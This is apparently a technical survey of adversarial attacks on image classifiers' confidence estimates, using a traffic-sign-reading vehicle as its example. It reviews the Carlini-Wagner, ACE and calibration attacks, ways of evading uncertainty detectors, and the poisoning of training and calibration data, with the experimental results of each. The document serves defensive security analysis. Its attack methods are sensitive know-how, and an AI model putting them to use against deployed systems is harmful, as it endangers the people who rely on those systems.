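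In *Robustness to Adversarial Examples through an Ensemble of Specialists* (2017), an ensemble of networks had a confidence below 0.5 on most of the attacked MNIST and CIFAR-10 images it misclassified. Rejecting answers below that level removed many errors and a few correct answers. But this result covers only the attacks tested. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a review of research on attacks, recommends using attacks that make minimal changes to the input to study how sensitive a classifier is, and attacks that maximise confidence to assess its security.

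### Carlini and Wagner's margin

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, made the desired confidence a setting of the attack. For a chosen wrong class $t$, their attack finds the change $\delta$ that minimises

$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c\,f(x+\delta), \qquad f(x') = \max\Bigl(\max_{i\neq t} Z_i(x') - Z_t(x'),\; -\kappa\Bigr)$$

Here $Z_i$ is the logit of class $i$, and $c$ is a weight that the attack chooses by repeated trial. The difference inside $f$ is the highest logit among the other classes minus the logit of class $t$. It becomes negative once class $t$ has the highest logit, and $f$ stops falling when that logit exceeds the next highest by κ. With κ = 0, going past the decision boundary does not reduce $f$ any further, and the first term keeps the change as small as possible. With a larger κ, the search continues until the logit of the wrong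 class is clearly higher than the rest.

If class $t$ leads each of the other $K-1$ classes by at least κ, its softmax output is at least

$$\frac{1}{1+(K-1)e^{-\kappa}}$$

For a classifier of 43 traffic signs, a κ of 6.7 is enough for a confidence of 0.95. Raising the vehicle's threshold to 0.99 increases the required κ only to 8.4.

A larger lead requires a larger perturbation. Carlini and Wagner found that the logit of the target class changes almost linearly along the straight line from the original image to the altered one, so the size of the required perturbation can be roughly estimated. In the earlier example of three classes with scores of 5, 1 and 0, the attacker first has to remove a lead of 4 to make the second class win. A confidence of 0.95 then requires the second class to lead by at most 3.6. If the scores keep changing at the same rate, the confident error needs at most 1.9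 times the perturbation that barely changes the prediction. For many standard models, this is still a small perturbation. On CIFAR-10, Carlini and Wagner's attack with κ = 0 succeeded on every image for randomly chosen target classes, with an average Euclidean distance of 0.33 on a 0-to-1 pixel scale. For comparison, changing every value in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives a distance of 1.74.

### Attacking a model the attacker cannot see

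A high κ also helps a black-box attacker, who can prepare the image on a substitute model and hope that it fools the real one. Carlini and Wagner trained two networks on separate halves of the MNIST training data and used attacks built on one against the other. The success rate rose steadily with κ and came close to 100% at about κ = 20. A likely explanation, given in *TREND* (2020), is that DeepFool and the κ = 0 attack tend to produce low-confidence examples that fit the details of a single network. *TREND* also found that a higher κ improved transfer but required a larger perturbation.

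On the substitute model, a logit lead of 20 gives a confidence above 0.9999999. Carlini and Wagner counted a transfer as successful when the second network gave a wrong label, whatever its confidence, so their success rate doesn't measure how often transferred images would pass a 0.95 confidence threshold.

Carlini and Wagner also attacked defensive distillation, a defence that had reduced the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. The defence trains a network with its logits divided by a temperature, such as 100, and removes the division after training. The logits then become so large that the confidence is almost exactly 1 for nearly every input, and the gradient often rounds to zero. Earlier attacks failed because they had no gradient to follow. Carlini and Wagner's attack uses the logits directly and succeeded on every image. Attacks prepared on an ordinary network also transferred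 to the distilled one, although reaching a 100% success rate required a κ of 40. The defence also made a confidence threshold useless, since hardly any answer would have fallen below it.

### Testing the threshold directly

PGD in its usual form lowers the softmax output of the true class, which does not guarantee a confident error. A loss of 10 means that the true class has an output of about 0.00005, but the rest could be spread across 42 other signs, and the vehicle would then slow down. *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* (2019) therefore uses PGD to maximise the highest output of any wrong class:

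$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\;\max_{k\neq y}\;p_k(x+\delta)$$

This attack also keeps a step only if it improves the objective, and otherwise reduces the step size.

The experiment set each model's confidence threshold so that it rejected at most 1% of correctly classified, unaltered images. The attacker then tried to make the model give a wrong answer with confidence above that threshold. The measure is a version of selective risk under attack. It is the share of images for which some permitted change yields an accepted wrong answer, among those for which some permitted change yields any accepted answer. The table gives the results for a standard MNIST model, with pixel values between 0 and 1.

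| What happens to the image | Error rate after the threshold |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.1% |
| Blur, noise and other corruption, no attacker | 32.8% |
| Attacker changes every pixel by up to 0.3 | 100% |
| Attacker makes changes up to a Euclidean distance of 3 | 100% |
| Attacker changes up to 15 of the 784 pixels freely | 92.3% |
| Attacker changes only a border two pixels wide | 87.7% |

The threshold reduced the error rate on unaltered digits from 0.4% to 0.1%, but it gave almost no protection against an attacker, even one who could not change the middle of the image. A change of 0.3 per pixel is large and visible, though people can still read the digits. Classifying MNIST digits is also far simpler than reading road signs.

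*Reinforcing Adversarial Robustness using Model Confidence Induced by Adversarial Training* (Wu, Jang and colleagues, 2017) defines the property a model would need to pass such a test. A model has $(p, q, \delta)$-separation if at most a share $q$ of inputs can be altered, within distance $\delta$, so that the model gives a wrong class a softmax output of at least $p$. For the vehicle, $p$ is 0.95 and the designer wants $q$ close to 0. For the MNIST model at its own threshold and a distance of 0.3, $q$ is close to 1.

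A low error rate in a test like this is harder to interpret than a high one, because the attacker may not have searched hard enough. *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* also tested a house-number classifier trained to have low confidence on altered images. The most successful single run of an attack gave an error rate of 23.6%. Taking the worst result for each image across seven attacks and 84 restarts raised it to 39.1%, so relying on that single run would have underestimated the error rate by about two-fifths.

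Designers also need to test whether an attacker can make the system reject good inputs. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (2023) tests this with an attack that lowers the confidence so that the classifier rejects a slightly altered image. A separate attack, which can alter the image more, searches for a wrong answer that the classifier accepts.

### Searching for errors that already exist

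Perturbations can also help an attacker who submits only unaltered images to find confident errors faster than by random search. *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors* (Bennette, Maurer and Sisti, 2020) describes a method for doing this, intended for people who audit classifiers. It uses a black-box attack to measure how much each image in an unlabelled collection must change before the classifier's answer changes, then compares that amount with what is usual at the same level of confidence. Images that need unusually little change are the best candidates for confident errors, so a person checks those first.

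Bennette and colleagues measured success by dividing the number of errors found by the number the confidences predict. If a search selects 100 images with confidence 0.9 and finds 20 errors, the ratio is 2, because a calibrated classifier should make 10. Their search achieved ratios above 1 even though they had applied temperature scaling to every classifier. The perturbations gave information about errors that the confidences did not contain, which both an auditor and an attacker could use.

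### Images that belong to no class

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) showed in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* that an attacker doesn't need to start with a real object. They used an evolutionary algorithm to produce images that people could not recognise but that networks classified with high confidence. The algorithm keeps the most confidently classified image so far for each class. It repeatedly picks one of these images, changes it at random and keeps the result if it beats the current best for any class. The algorithm needs only the confidences that the network reports, so a black-box attacker with enough queries could run it.

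In fewer than 50 generations, every run on MNIST produced images resembling television static that the network classified as digits with at least 99.99% confidence. On ImageNet, after 20,000 generations of changing pixels independently, the median confidence across the 1,000 classes was only 21.59%, although 45 classes had an image above 99%. Nguyen and colleagues then generated the images from mathematical functions that tend to produce symmetry and repetition. The median rose to 88.11% after 5,000 generations, similar to the confidence on natural photographs. Many of these images contained a fragment typical of the class, such as red stitching on white for a baseball.

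Retraining an MNIST network with the images as a separate "fooling" class enabled it to recognise those images, but the algorithm still found new ones that fooled it, even after many rounds.

A simple gradient step can replace the evolutionary search. Goodfellow and colleagues gave an MNIST network 10,000 images of random noise, and it assigned a confidence above 0.5 to 98.35% of them, with an average confidence of 92.8%. They could train a network to stop doing this, but a single FGSM step applied to the noise fooled it again. *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* reports a stronger test that starts from noise and uses PGD to raise the confidence. Both the standard MNIST model and a model trained with ordinary adversarial training accepted all the resulting images.

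### Attacks on out-of-distribution detectors

A designer might add an out-of-distribution detector, which scores how unlike the training data an input is and rejects it if the score is too high. The simplest detector rejects inputs that the classifier labels with low confidence, and PGD on noise images defeats it. Other detectors measure uncertainty differently. Monte Carlo dropout, for instance, runs the network many times, each time with a random selection of units switched off, and measures how much the outputs vary.

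In *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification*, Ledda, Angioni and colleagues (2023) report that one such defence, a threshold on the variance, rejected 96% of attacked CIFAR-10 images and only 1% of normal ones. A new attack that reduced the variance as well as changing the label got past the same defence 98% of the time. It needed a large perturbation, because the variance first rises as the answer changes from right to wrong and falls only once the wrong class is well ahead. An attack that stops as soon as the label changes is therefore easy to catch with either a variance threshold or a confidence threshold. Ledda and colleagues also describe an attack that pushes the confidence in a wrong class above 95% while keeping the uncertainty no higher than for the original image, so a vehicle that checked both numbers would act on the wrong answer.

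The attacker's task may be easier when the input belongs to no class at all. There is no correct answer to overturn, so the attacker only has to find

$$\min_{\|\delta\|<\varepsilon}\;U(x+\delta)$$

where $U$ is the detector's measure of uncertainty. For a poster that shows no traffic sign, any confident answer is wrong. The same objective works on real signs if the attacker wants to leave the label unchanged.

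Measuring distance from familiar data does not necessarily prevent confident wrong answers. Deterministic uncertainty quantification, or DUQ, uses a neural network to turn an image into a list of features, then compares them with a central point for each class using a radial basis function. Ledda and colleagues argue that DUQ is easy to attack without adversarial training, because moving the features towards the wrong centre both changes the answer and lowers the uncertainty. The proof that confidence fades far from the data applies to distance between images, but in DUQ a small change to an image can move its features a long way.

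### What the analyst can take from these results

The confidence figures above come from networks built between 2014 and 2019. *Beyond Overconfidence* found that current image models tend to be underconfident on familiar data, which could make confident errors harder to produce. If a designer halves all the logits of the 43-sign classifier, the lead an attacker needs to reach 0.95 confidence rises from 6.7 to 13.4, measured in the original logits. Whether an attacker can achieve that lead within the allowed perturbation depends on the model, so the designer has to run a confidence-maximising attack on the classifier that will go into the vehicle.

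For a standard model, the analyst should assume that a white-box attacker who can alter the camera image will cause misreadings confident enough to pass the threshold. If the threshold stops nine out of ten ordinary misreadings, the analyst can reduce P tenfold for those, but not for misreadings caused by such an attacker. P for an attack also depends on how often anyone attempts one, which these experiments can't be used to estimate because the researchers launched every attack themselves.

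## Experiments that distort confidence and leave the answer unchanged

An attacker can defeat a confidence threshold without changing any of the classifier's answers. A perturbation too small to push an image across the boundary between two classes can still move it closer to that boundary, which lowers the confidence, or farther away, which raises it.

### The ACE algorithm

Galil and El-Yaniv call their algorithm ACE, for Attack on Confidence Estimation. It takes an image $x$, its true label $y$ and a step size ε, and works as follows.

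1. Ask the attacked network for its answer to $x$.
2. Compute how the confidence in that answer changes with each pixel, and keep only the direction: $s = \operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x\, \hat p(x))$.
3. If the answer is right, lower the confidence with $\tilde x = x - \varepsilon s$. If it is wrong, raise the confidence with $\tilde x = x + \varepsilon s$.
4. Ask the network for its answer to $\tilde x$. If the label is the same as before, return $\tilde x$.
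5. If the label has changed, halve ε and go back to step 3. After 15 failures, return the original image.

A white-box attacker computes the gradient in step 2 on the attacked network, while a black-box attacker computes it on a group of substitute networks and needs only the attacked network's labels.

Suppose the vehicle's classifier reads two signs as 70. The first is a 70 sign, read with confidence 0.96, and the second is a 20 sign, read with confidence 0.93. If ACE lowers the first confidence to 0.94 and raises the second to 0.96, the vehicle slows down at the 70 sign and speeds up at the 20 sign, although the classifier still reads both signs as 70.

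Galil and El-Yaniv tested ACE on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet. They measured the damage by the area under the risk-coverage curve, which is the selective risk averaged over all levels of coverage, multiplied by 1,000. The table shows their results for a step of 0.005 on a 0-to-1 pixel scale, or 1.3 on a 0-to-255 scale. The last two columns follow from the accuracy alone. If the confidence ranking were random, the selective risk would equal the ordinary error rate $e$ at every coverage. If every wrong answer had higher confidence than every right one, the area would be $e(1+\ln(1/e))$.

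| Network | Accuracy | No attack | Black-box | White-box | Random ranking | Worst possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 76.01% | 69.9 | 436.9 | 555.4 | 240 | 582 |
| DenseNet161 | 77.15% | 66.8 | 209.8 | 521.6 | 229 | 566 |
| EfficientNetB0 | 77.67% | 69.1 | 185.1 | 553.3 | 223 | 558 |
| VGG16 | 73.48% | 80.5 | 207.8 | 572.3 | 265 | 617 |

The white-box attack came close to producing the worst possible ranking by confidence without changing accuracy. EfficientNetB0 gets 22.3% of the images wrong, and after the attack, almost all of the 20% of answers with the highest confidence were wrong.

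The black-box attack would probably do less damage to a typical target than it did to ResNet50, because the ten substitute networks were also ResNet50s. On the other three networks in the table, the same attack left the ranking slightly better than random. A black-box attacker needed a larger step of 0.05, about 13 on a 0 to 255 scale, to make the ranking worse than random on all of them.

White-box ACE did harm even with a step of 0.0005, which raised ResNet50's area to 269. But that step is about an eighth of the smallest change an ordinary 8-bit image can store, so an attacker could make it only after the software had converted the image to decimal numbers. This result therefore matters less for a vehicle than the one at 0.005.

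### Ensembles, dropout and a trained reject option

ACE also works against ensembles, which average the outputs of several separately trained networks and are a possible better measure of uncertainty than the softmax output. At a white-box step of 0.0005, the area was 269 for a single ResNet50, 177 for an ensemble of three and 134 for an ensemble of ten. At 0.005, the area for the ensemble of ten reached 510, which is far worse than random.

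Ledda and colleagues, by contrast, found that ensembles were the least robust of the methods they tested. Their overconfidence attacks on CIFAR-10 used 150 steps and budgets of up to 8/255. At the largest budget, the variance between the members of a five-network ensemble fell to about 0.000001, compared with about 0.0001 between repeated runs of a network with Monte Carlo dropout. The two findings are compatible because averaging several networks helps against a single tiny step, but an attacker with more steps and a larger budget can make all the members agree.

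Monte Carlo dropout resisted ACE only slightly better than the plain softmax output did. For VGG16 with 30 runs per image, the black-box attack with a step size of 0.005 raised the area from 86.1 to 188.9, compared with 207.8 for softmax. Using 10 runs instead of 30 made no difference. At the same step size, a white-box attacker did more damage by attacking the softmax output than by attacking the dropout measure, so an attacker doesn't need to know which measure the system uses.

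SelectiveNet is a network with an extra output that learns during training which inputs to reject. Galil and El-Yaniv attacked a CIFAR-10 version that accepted 77.8% of the test images. The attack raised its selective risk, the error rate on accepted images, from 0.67% to 8.29%. The network misclassified 6.46% of all the images, so its selective risk would be 8.30% if all of those errors were among the accepted 77.8%. Under attack, the reject option therefore caught almost none of the errors.

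### Four attacks and a random search

Obadinma and colleagues studied calibration rather than ranking, and defined four attacks. For an image whose predicted class is $k$, the underconfidence attack minimises the lead over the runner-up and the overconfidence attack minimises the distance from full confidence:

$$\text{underconfidence: } \min_{\tilde x}\; p_k(\tilde x) - \max_{j\neq k} p_j(\tilde x), \qquad \text{overconfidence: } \min_{\tilde x}\; 1 - p_k(\tilde x)$$

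Both the attack that lowers confidence and the one that raises it must keep $k$ as the predicted class. The maximum miscalibration attack lowers confidence in right answers and raises it in wrong ones, as ACE does. The random confidence attack draws a target between $1/K$ and 1 for each image and moves the confidence towards it. These values look less suspicious than a mass of extreme ones, but they carry almost no information.

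The black-box version uses a random search called Square Attack. It changes a square patch at a random place in the image and queries the network. It keeps the change only if the objective improves and the label stays the same. The search stops when the objective falls below 0.01 or after 1,000 attempts. Unlike ACE, it needs the network's confidence as well as its label, so it is harder to use against a system that doesn't reveal its confidence.

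Obadinma and colleagues ran the attacks on 500 test images per dataset and changed each pixel by at most 0.05. The table shows their results for ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 and on photographs of German traffic signs.

| Attack | CIFAR-100: ECE | Average confidence | Median queries | Traffic signs: ECE | Average confidence | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.052 | 0.916 | – | 0.019 | 0.980 | – |
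| Underconfidence | 0.540 | 0.465 | 43 | 0.396 | 0.591 | 103 |
| Overconfidence | 0.124 | 0.996 | 1 | 0.029 | 0.998 | 1 |
| Maximum miscalibration | 0.606 | 0.502 | 42 | 0.419 | 0.597 | 102 |
| Random confidence | 0.558 | 0.514 | 43 | 0.399 | 0.599 | 105 |

A vision transformer, a newer type of network, was no more resistant to attack on traffic signs. The maximum miscalibration attack raised its ECE from 0.040 to 0.519. Larger models usually took more queries to attack, but their calibration error afterward was not consistently smaller.

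These values are well below the theoretical ceiling of $1 - q/K$. Obadinma and colleagues attribute this to the limited number of attempts, but the stopping rule must also contribute. The underconfidence search ends when the top two classes are nearly tied, and the confidence can still be about 0.5 at that point. Much lower confidence is possible. *Towards Calibration Enhanced Network by Inverse Adversarial Attack* (2025) shows a photograph of a Samoyed dog that a ResNet50 still classified correctly after a perturbation of 0.03, but with a confidence of 0.023. A drop that large would not change the vehicle's behavior, since it already slows down at 0.5.

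### Why a harmless-looking ECE can hide a dangerous attack

The overconfidence attack raised the ECE on traffic signs only from 0.019 to 0.029. On Caltech-101, a collection of photographs in 101 classes, it improved the ECE of a ResNet-50 from 0.035 to 0.028. The ECE stays low because most of the classifiers' answers are right. If an attacker raises every confidence to 1, the ECE equals the error rate, which is 0.028 for the traffic-sign classifier. This attack is therefore harder to detect from the ECE when the classifier is more accurate.

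A confidence threshold, however, is meant to catch those few errors. Suppose that without an attack the vehicle's threshold catches nine out of ten misreadings. With an error rate of 2.8%, the vehicle then acts on a misreading at 0.28% of signs. If an overconfidence attack pushes every answer above 0.95, the vehicle acts on a misreading at 2.8% of signs. P increases tenfold, while the ECE rises by 0.01.

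The traffic-sign experiment does not prove that the attack would get every misreading past the threshold. With an average confidence of 0.998, up to 4% of the answers could still be below 0.95. Only 2.8% of the answers were wrong, so all of the wrong ones could be below 0.95. The sample of errors is also small, at 14 of the 500 images. ACE's results on ImageNet are better evidence that this kind of attack affects wrong answers, because thousands of them moved to the top of the ranking.

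Raising confidence is also harder than lowering it. For traffic signs that started at about 0.9, Obadinma and colleagues' search needed a median of 8 queries to lower the confidence by 0.1, but 63 to raise it to about 0.99. This is partly because the increase requires a larger change in the logits. With two classes, a confidence of 0.9 corresponds to a logit lead of 2.2. The attacker has to reduce that lead by 0.8 to reach 0.8, but increase it by 2.4 to reach 0.99. It is therefore easier to make the vehicle slow down, and the attacker can use nearly every sign to do so. To make the vehicle act on a misreading without changing the label, the attacker has to raise the confidence on one of the few signs that the classifier already gets wrong.

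### Attacks with more knowledge, and with less

In this study, the white-box attacks were weaker than the random search, even though they used gradients. On CIFAR-100, the maximum miscalibration attack reached an ECE of 0.187 with gradients and 0.606 without them. Obadinma and colleagues used PGD, whose strongest steps tended to change the label, so they discarded a random part of each step (95% of it in the underconfidence attack) and ran only ten steps. The white-box figures are a poor guide to the worst case, because a better-designed white-box attack could at least match the random search.

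Attacks also transferred between models, but with less effect. Images altered with PGD to make a vision transformer underconfident lowered a ResNet-50's average confidence on CIFAR-100 from 0.916 to 0.729. When Obadinma and colleagues averaged the two networks' outputs as a defence, the same kind of images lowered average confidence from 0.920 to 0.637, but the ECE rose only from 0.028 to 0.048.

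That small ECE is not a sign of safety, because the attack changed many answers. The ECE is never smaller than the difference between average confidence and accuracy, so the pair's accuracy must have fallen from at least 0.89 to at most 0.69. An attacker who can't check the predicted label on the real system can't guarantee that it stays the same, so monitoring accuracy may expose an attack that would be invisible if the attacker had direct access.

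### How well detectors cope

Obadinma and colleagues also tested three detectors of adversarial images. Local intrinsic dimensionality measures how an image's internal features are spaced relative to those of other images. The Mahalanobis detector measures how far the features are from the average for each class, and SpectralDefense checks for unusual frequency patterns. The table gives the area under the ROC curve for traffic signs. A value of 1 means perfect detection, and 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

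| Detector | Ordinary Square Attack | Underconfidence | Overconfidence | Maximum miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | 0.863 | 0.714 | 0.725 | 0.724 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.955 | 0.837 | 0.744 | 0.856 |
| SpectralDefense | 0.991 | 0.830 | 0.504 | 0.831 |

SpectralDefense detected label-changing attacks almost perfectly but did no better than chance on overconfidence attacks. This may be partly because many overconfidence attacks changed so little. The median one took a single query, so at least half of the completed attacks changed no more than one square.

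SpectralDefense still worked against the PGD versions of the attacks on traffic signs, scoring at least 0.948. But none of these attacks was designed to evade the detectors. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) warns that detectors which look convincing against fixed attacks often fail once the attacker knows about them. The scores in the table are therefore best read as upper limits on what the same detectors would achieve against such an attacker.

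### A family of four attacks on the training loss

Emde and colleagues put label-preserving attacks into a single formula. Their (η, ω) attacks solve

$$\max_{\|\gamma\|\le\varepsilon,\; F(x+\gamma)=F(x)} \;\eta\,\mathcal L\bigl(f(x+\gamma),\,\omega\bigr)$$

where $\gamma$ is the perturbation, $F$ the predicted label, $f$ the full list of softmax outputs and $\mathcal L$ the usual training loss, which is large when class ω has a low output. The attacker chooses η as 1 or −1, to lower or raise the output of class ω, and chooses ω as either the true class $y$ or the predicted class $\hat y$.

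With η = 1 and ω = $y$, the attack lowers confidence in right answers. When the answer is wrong, it lowers the probability of the true class, which usually raises confidence in the wrong answer. Emde and colleagues describe ACE as essentially a special case of this attack. With ω = $\hat y$ instead, the attack lowers or raises confidence in every answer, right or wrong.

The experiments tested the family of attacks using up to 100 steps of projected gradient descent (PGD), stopping before any step that would change the predicted label. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) of standard models, computed with an equal number of predictions in each bin.

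| Attack | CIFAR-10, budget 8/255 | ImageNet, 2/255 | ImageNet, 3/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.06% | 3.70% | 3.70% |
| Lower the true class (1, $y$) | 18.79% | 47.23% | 46.92% |
| Raise the true class (−1, $y$) | 2.49% | 1.06% | 10.62% |
| Lower the predicted class (1, $\hat y$) | 11.87% | 25.17% | 27.84% |
| Raise the predicted class (−1, $\hat y$) | 5.19% | 23.72% | 23.73% |

The overconfidence attack in the last row is much more visible here than on traffic signs because the ImageNet model, a ResNet50, gets about 24% of its answers wrong. With every confidence close to 1, one would expect a calibration error of about 24%.

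Unusually for an attack, raising the output of the true class makes right answers more confident and wrong ones less confident. At 2/255 it reduced the calibration error to 1.06%. At 3/255 the error was 10.62%, presumably because the model had become underconfident, with its confidence in right answers lower than its accuracy at each confidence level. An operator who monitors calibration could mistake the result at 2/255 for an improvement.

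The strongest attack did slightly worse with a budget of 3/255 than with 2/255. Galil and El-Yaniv similarly found that ACE sometimes did more damage at high coverage with a step of 0.005 than with a step of 0.05. An attacker who must keep the label the same often reaches the class boundary before using up the budget. Limiting the attacker's budget therefore gives less protection against these attacks than against attacks that change the label.

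### Defences

Obadinma and colleagues tested defences against their maximum miscalibration attack. The table shows the results for ResNet-50.

| Defence | CIFAR-100: ECE before | ECE after attack | Traffic signs: ECE before | ECE after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.052 | 0.606 | 0.019 | 0.419 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.034 | 0.643 | 0.019 | 0.396 |
| Splines | 0.020 | 0.681 | 0.018 | 0.129 |
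| AAA | 0.038 | 0.225 | 0.023 | 0.071 |
| Adversarial training | 0.035 | 0.431 | 0.017 | 0.160 |
| CAAT | 0.048 | 0.504 | 0.020 | 0.324 |
| Compression scaling | 0.051 | 0.218 | 0.019 | 0.097 |

Temperature scaling improved calibration on unaltered CIFAR-100 images but did not help under attack, because it learns its single correction from unaltered images. Spline calibration, which fits a smooth curve from the old confidence to the new one, has the same limitation. On CIFAR-100, it was the best method before the attack and the worst after it, although it worked fairly well on traffic signs.

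AAA (Adversarial Attack on Attackers) slightly changes the network's outputs so that an attacker who relies on them searches in the wrong direction. It had the lowest ECE of all on attacked traffic signs. However, a white-box attacker can take gradients from the underlying network, and black-box ACE takes them from substitute networks, so AAA would not mislead either in the same way.

Adversarial training, which changes the network itself, reduced the ECE under attack on both datasets but lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 0.881 to 0.790. Calibration attack adversarial training (CAAT) trains on images from underconfidence and overconfidence attacks instead of attacks that change the label. It still did worse against calibration attacks than ordinary adversarial training, possibly because it generates its training images with the white-box attacks, which were much weaker than the random search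 the researchers used to test it.

### Would compression scaling survive an attacker who knows about it?

Compression scaling, which Obadinma and colleagues designed for these attacks, had the lowest ECE after the attack in five of their six combinations of network and dataset. It rests on the observation that an accurate classifier normally has high confidence, so if the confidences suddenly drop, an attack is probably responsible and the system should move them back up. The method squeezes the whole range of confidence into its top few bins. With the top three of 15 bins, the result is roughly

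$$\hat p_{\text{new}} = 0.8 + 0.2\,\hat p$$

so that 0.5 becomes 0.9 and 0.75 becomes 0.95.

This defence would limit the ECE even against an attacker who knows the formula. Every correct answer has a confidence of at least 0.8, so the gap between its confidence and 1 is at most 0.2. The gap for a wrong answer is at most 1, so the ECE of a classifier with accuracy $q$ can't exceed $0.2q + (1-q)$. For the traffic-sign classifier, this limit is 0.22, about half the ECE that the attack produced without the defence.

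The defence does not help a system that uses a confidence threshold. The formula keeps the answers in the same order, so it leaves the risk-coverage curve under attack unchanged. If the vehicle keeps its threshold at 0.95, it now acts on every answer with an original confidence of 0.75 or more, so it accepts more errors even without an attack. If the designer raises the threshold to 0.99 to compensate, the vehicle accepts and rejects the same signs as it would have without the defence.

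Obadinma and colleagues argue that the ranking of answers by confidence might survive an attack. Wrong answers tend to start with lower confidence, and raising confidence is slow, so many errors may remain near the bottom, where a system could remove them by rejecting a fixed percentage of answers. But this holds only if the attacker stops early or spreads the effort over all images. An attacker who knows how the system works would concentrate on the wrong answers and continue until they rank above the right ones. White-box ACE achieved that ranking on ImageNet in a single step.

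Compression scaling also helps attackers who do change the label. If a confidence of 0.75 before scaling is enough to pass, a wrong class among the 43 sign classes needs a logit lead of at most 4.8 instead of 6.7. The method can therefore achieve the low ECE in the table while making these attacks easier, which is a reason to test defences by selective risk as well as by calibration.

### Do the attacker's advantages hold outside the laboratory?

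ACE and the maximum miscalibration attack require the attacker to know whether each answer is right. Galil and El-Yaniv regard this as a weakness for large-scale attacks, because true labels may be hard to get. For example, someone attacking a loan company cannot know which applicants will default. Galil and El-Yaniv suggest using another accurate model to predict the labels, or ignoring whether answers are right and raising the confidence of one kind of answer, such as "approve the loan".

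An attacker can find a traffic sign's true label by reading the sign, but may not need it. An attack that raises every confidence disables the threshold without using the true labels. Coverage rises to 100%, and the selective risk becomes the classifier's ordinary error rate. Ledda and colleagues' overconfidence attacks work this way, by pushing the outputs towards whichever class is already the most likely.

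They also showed that such attacks work on images from outside the training classes. They mixed 600 images from CIFAR-10, on which they had trained the networks, with 900 from CIFAR-100, and attacked the CIFAR-100 images. With a large enough perturbation, the systems began to reject CIFAR-10 images before CIFAR-100 images. Similarly, the vehicle might accept a poster as a speed limit sign but reject a real one and slow down.

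A more serious limit is that the researchers attacked every image in the test set, so the figures describe a vehicle whose camera feed is under continuous attack. If an attacker altered only 1% of a fleet's images, the fleet's ECE and risk-coverage curve would look much more normal than the ones above. For a single altered sign, the analyst needs to know how often the attack moves the confidence of a wrong answer above 0.95 or that of a right answer below it. None of these studies reports that rate for traffic signs, though a supplier could measure it with the same attacks.

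The attacks work on more than the tiny images in CIFAR. The strongest results come from ImageNet, which has a thousand classes and full-sized photographs. *The Confidence Trap* (2026) adapts the underconfidence and overconfidence attacks to graph neural networks, which classify the points of a network, such as papers linked by citations. The attacker changes links instead of pixels and must still leave the predicted label unchanged.

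All the image experiments, however, were digital. Many of the perturbations changed each pixel by only one or two brightness levels, which a camera would not pick up if they were printed on a road sign. An attacker with access to the camera image could also cause confident misreadings. The main reasons to leave the predicted labels unchanged would be to avoid an accuracy monitor or to make the vehicle slow down at signs it has read correctly.

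## Experiments that tamper with training data, calibration data or the model itself

An attacker who tampers with the training data, the calibration data or the model's weights can make a classifier's confidence wrong even on unaltered inputs. Tests on clean data may not reveal this, because the attacker can limit the effect to inputs outside the test set.

### Poisoned training data

Data poisoning means adding or changing training examples so that the finished model misbehaves. The poisoned examples can look normal. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2018) describes an attack that uses only correctly labelled images. The attacker chooses a target image and alters images of another class until their internal features in the network nearly match the target's. A network trained on the altered images assigns the target to that other class but performs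 normally on other images. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (Zhu, 2019) extends the attack to networks that the attacker cannot inspect.

Zeng, Yue and colleagues (2023), in *Manipulating Out-Domain Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Neural Networks via Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning*, added correctly labelled examples to the training data to raise a model's confidence on a chosen out-of-distribution input that it would normally reject. The poison creates a region of false high confidence around that input. The attack worked on several image datasets and on a detector of COVID-19 misinformation, without reducing overall performance. Someone who poisoned a traffic-sign dataset this way could make a vehicle read a chosen roadside poster as a speed limit. A test set of road signs would not include the poster, so accuracy, ECE and the risk-coverage curve would all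 look normal.

*Data Poisoning Attacks against Conformal Prediction* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) measures how much poisoned data an attacker needs. Conformal prediction gives a set of possible classes instead of one answer, and uses held-out data to make the sets contain the true class at a chosen rate, such as 90%. A small set indicates confidence, so a vehicle that reads road signs might act only when the set contains a single sign. The attacker did not know the victim's model or training data, but had similar data and could train a substitute model. The attack chooses poison images that, during training, push the weights as closely as possible in the way that would shrink the target's set.

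Poisoning 2% of the CIFAR-10 training data, with no pixel changed by more than 16/255, shrank the average conformal prediction set for the targets from 2.0 classes to about 1.04. Random noise in the same share of images had much less effect. Overall coverage, the share of sets that contain the true class, stayed about the same. With three existing defences against poisoning, the attack still reduced set size by 34% to 39%, compared with 46% without them. Li and colleagues designed the attack to leave the predicted labels correct so that it would stay hidden. The experiment therefore shows that poisoning can create false certainty, but not how often it would get a misread sign past the vehicle's check.

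*Provably Reliable Conformal Prediction Sets in the Presence of Data Poisoning* (Scholten and Günnemann, 2024) explains that the 90% guarantee still holds when the training data are poisoned, as long as the calibration data are clean and the attacker doesn't know them. But the guarantee is an average over all inputs, so poisoning can still change individual prediction sets. An attacker who knows the calibration data can also break the guarantee by training the model to behave differently on those data than on new inputs.

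### Poisoned calibration data

Calibration sets are often much smaller than training sets, so a few bad labels can matter. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2024), in *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets*, tested this on CIFAR-10 with 100 to 150 calibration images. Conformal prediction scores how well each image's label fits and sets a threshold that about 90% of the scores pass, so only 10 to 15 images fall below it. If an attacker relabels one of these images with a class the model prefers, its score rises and the threshold moves up. The prediction sets become smaller and miss the true class more often.

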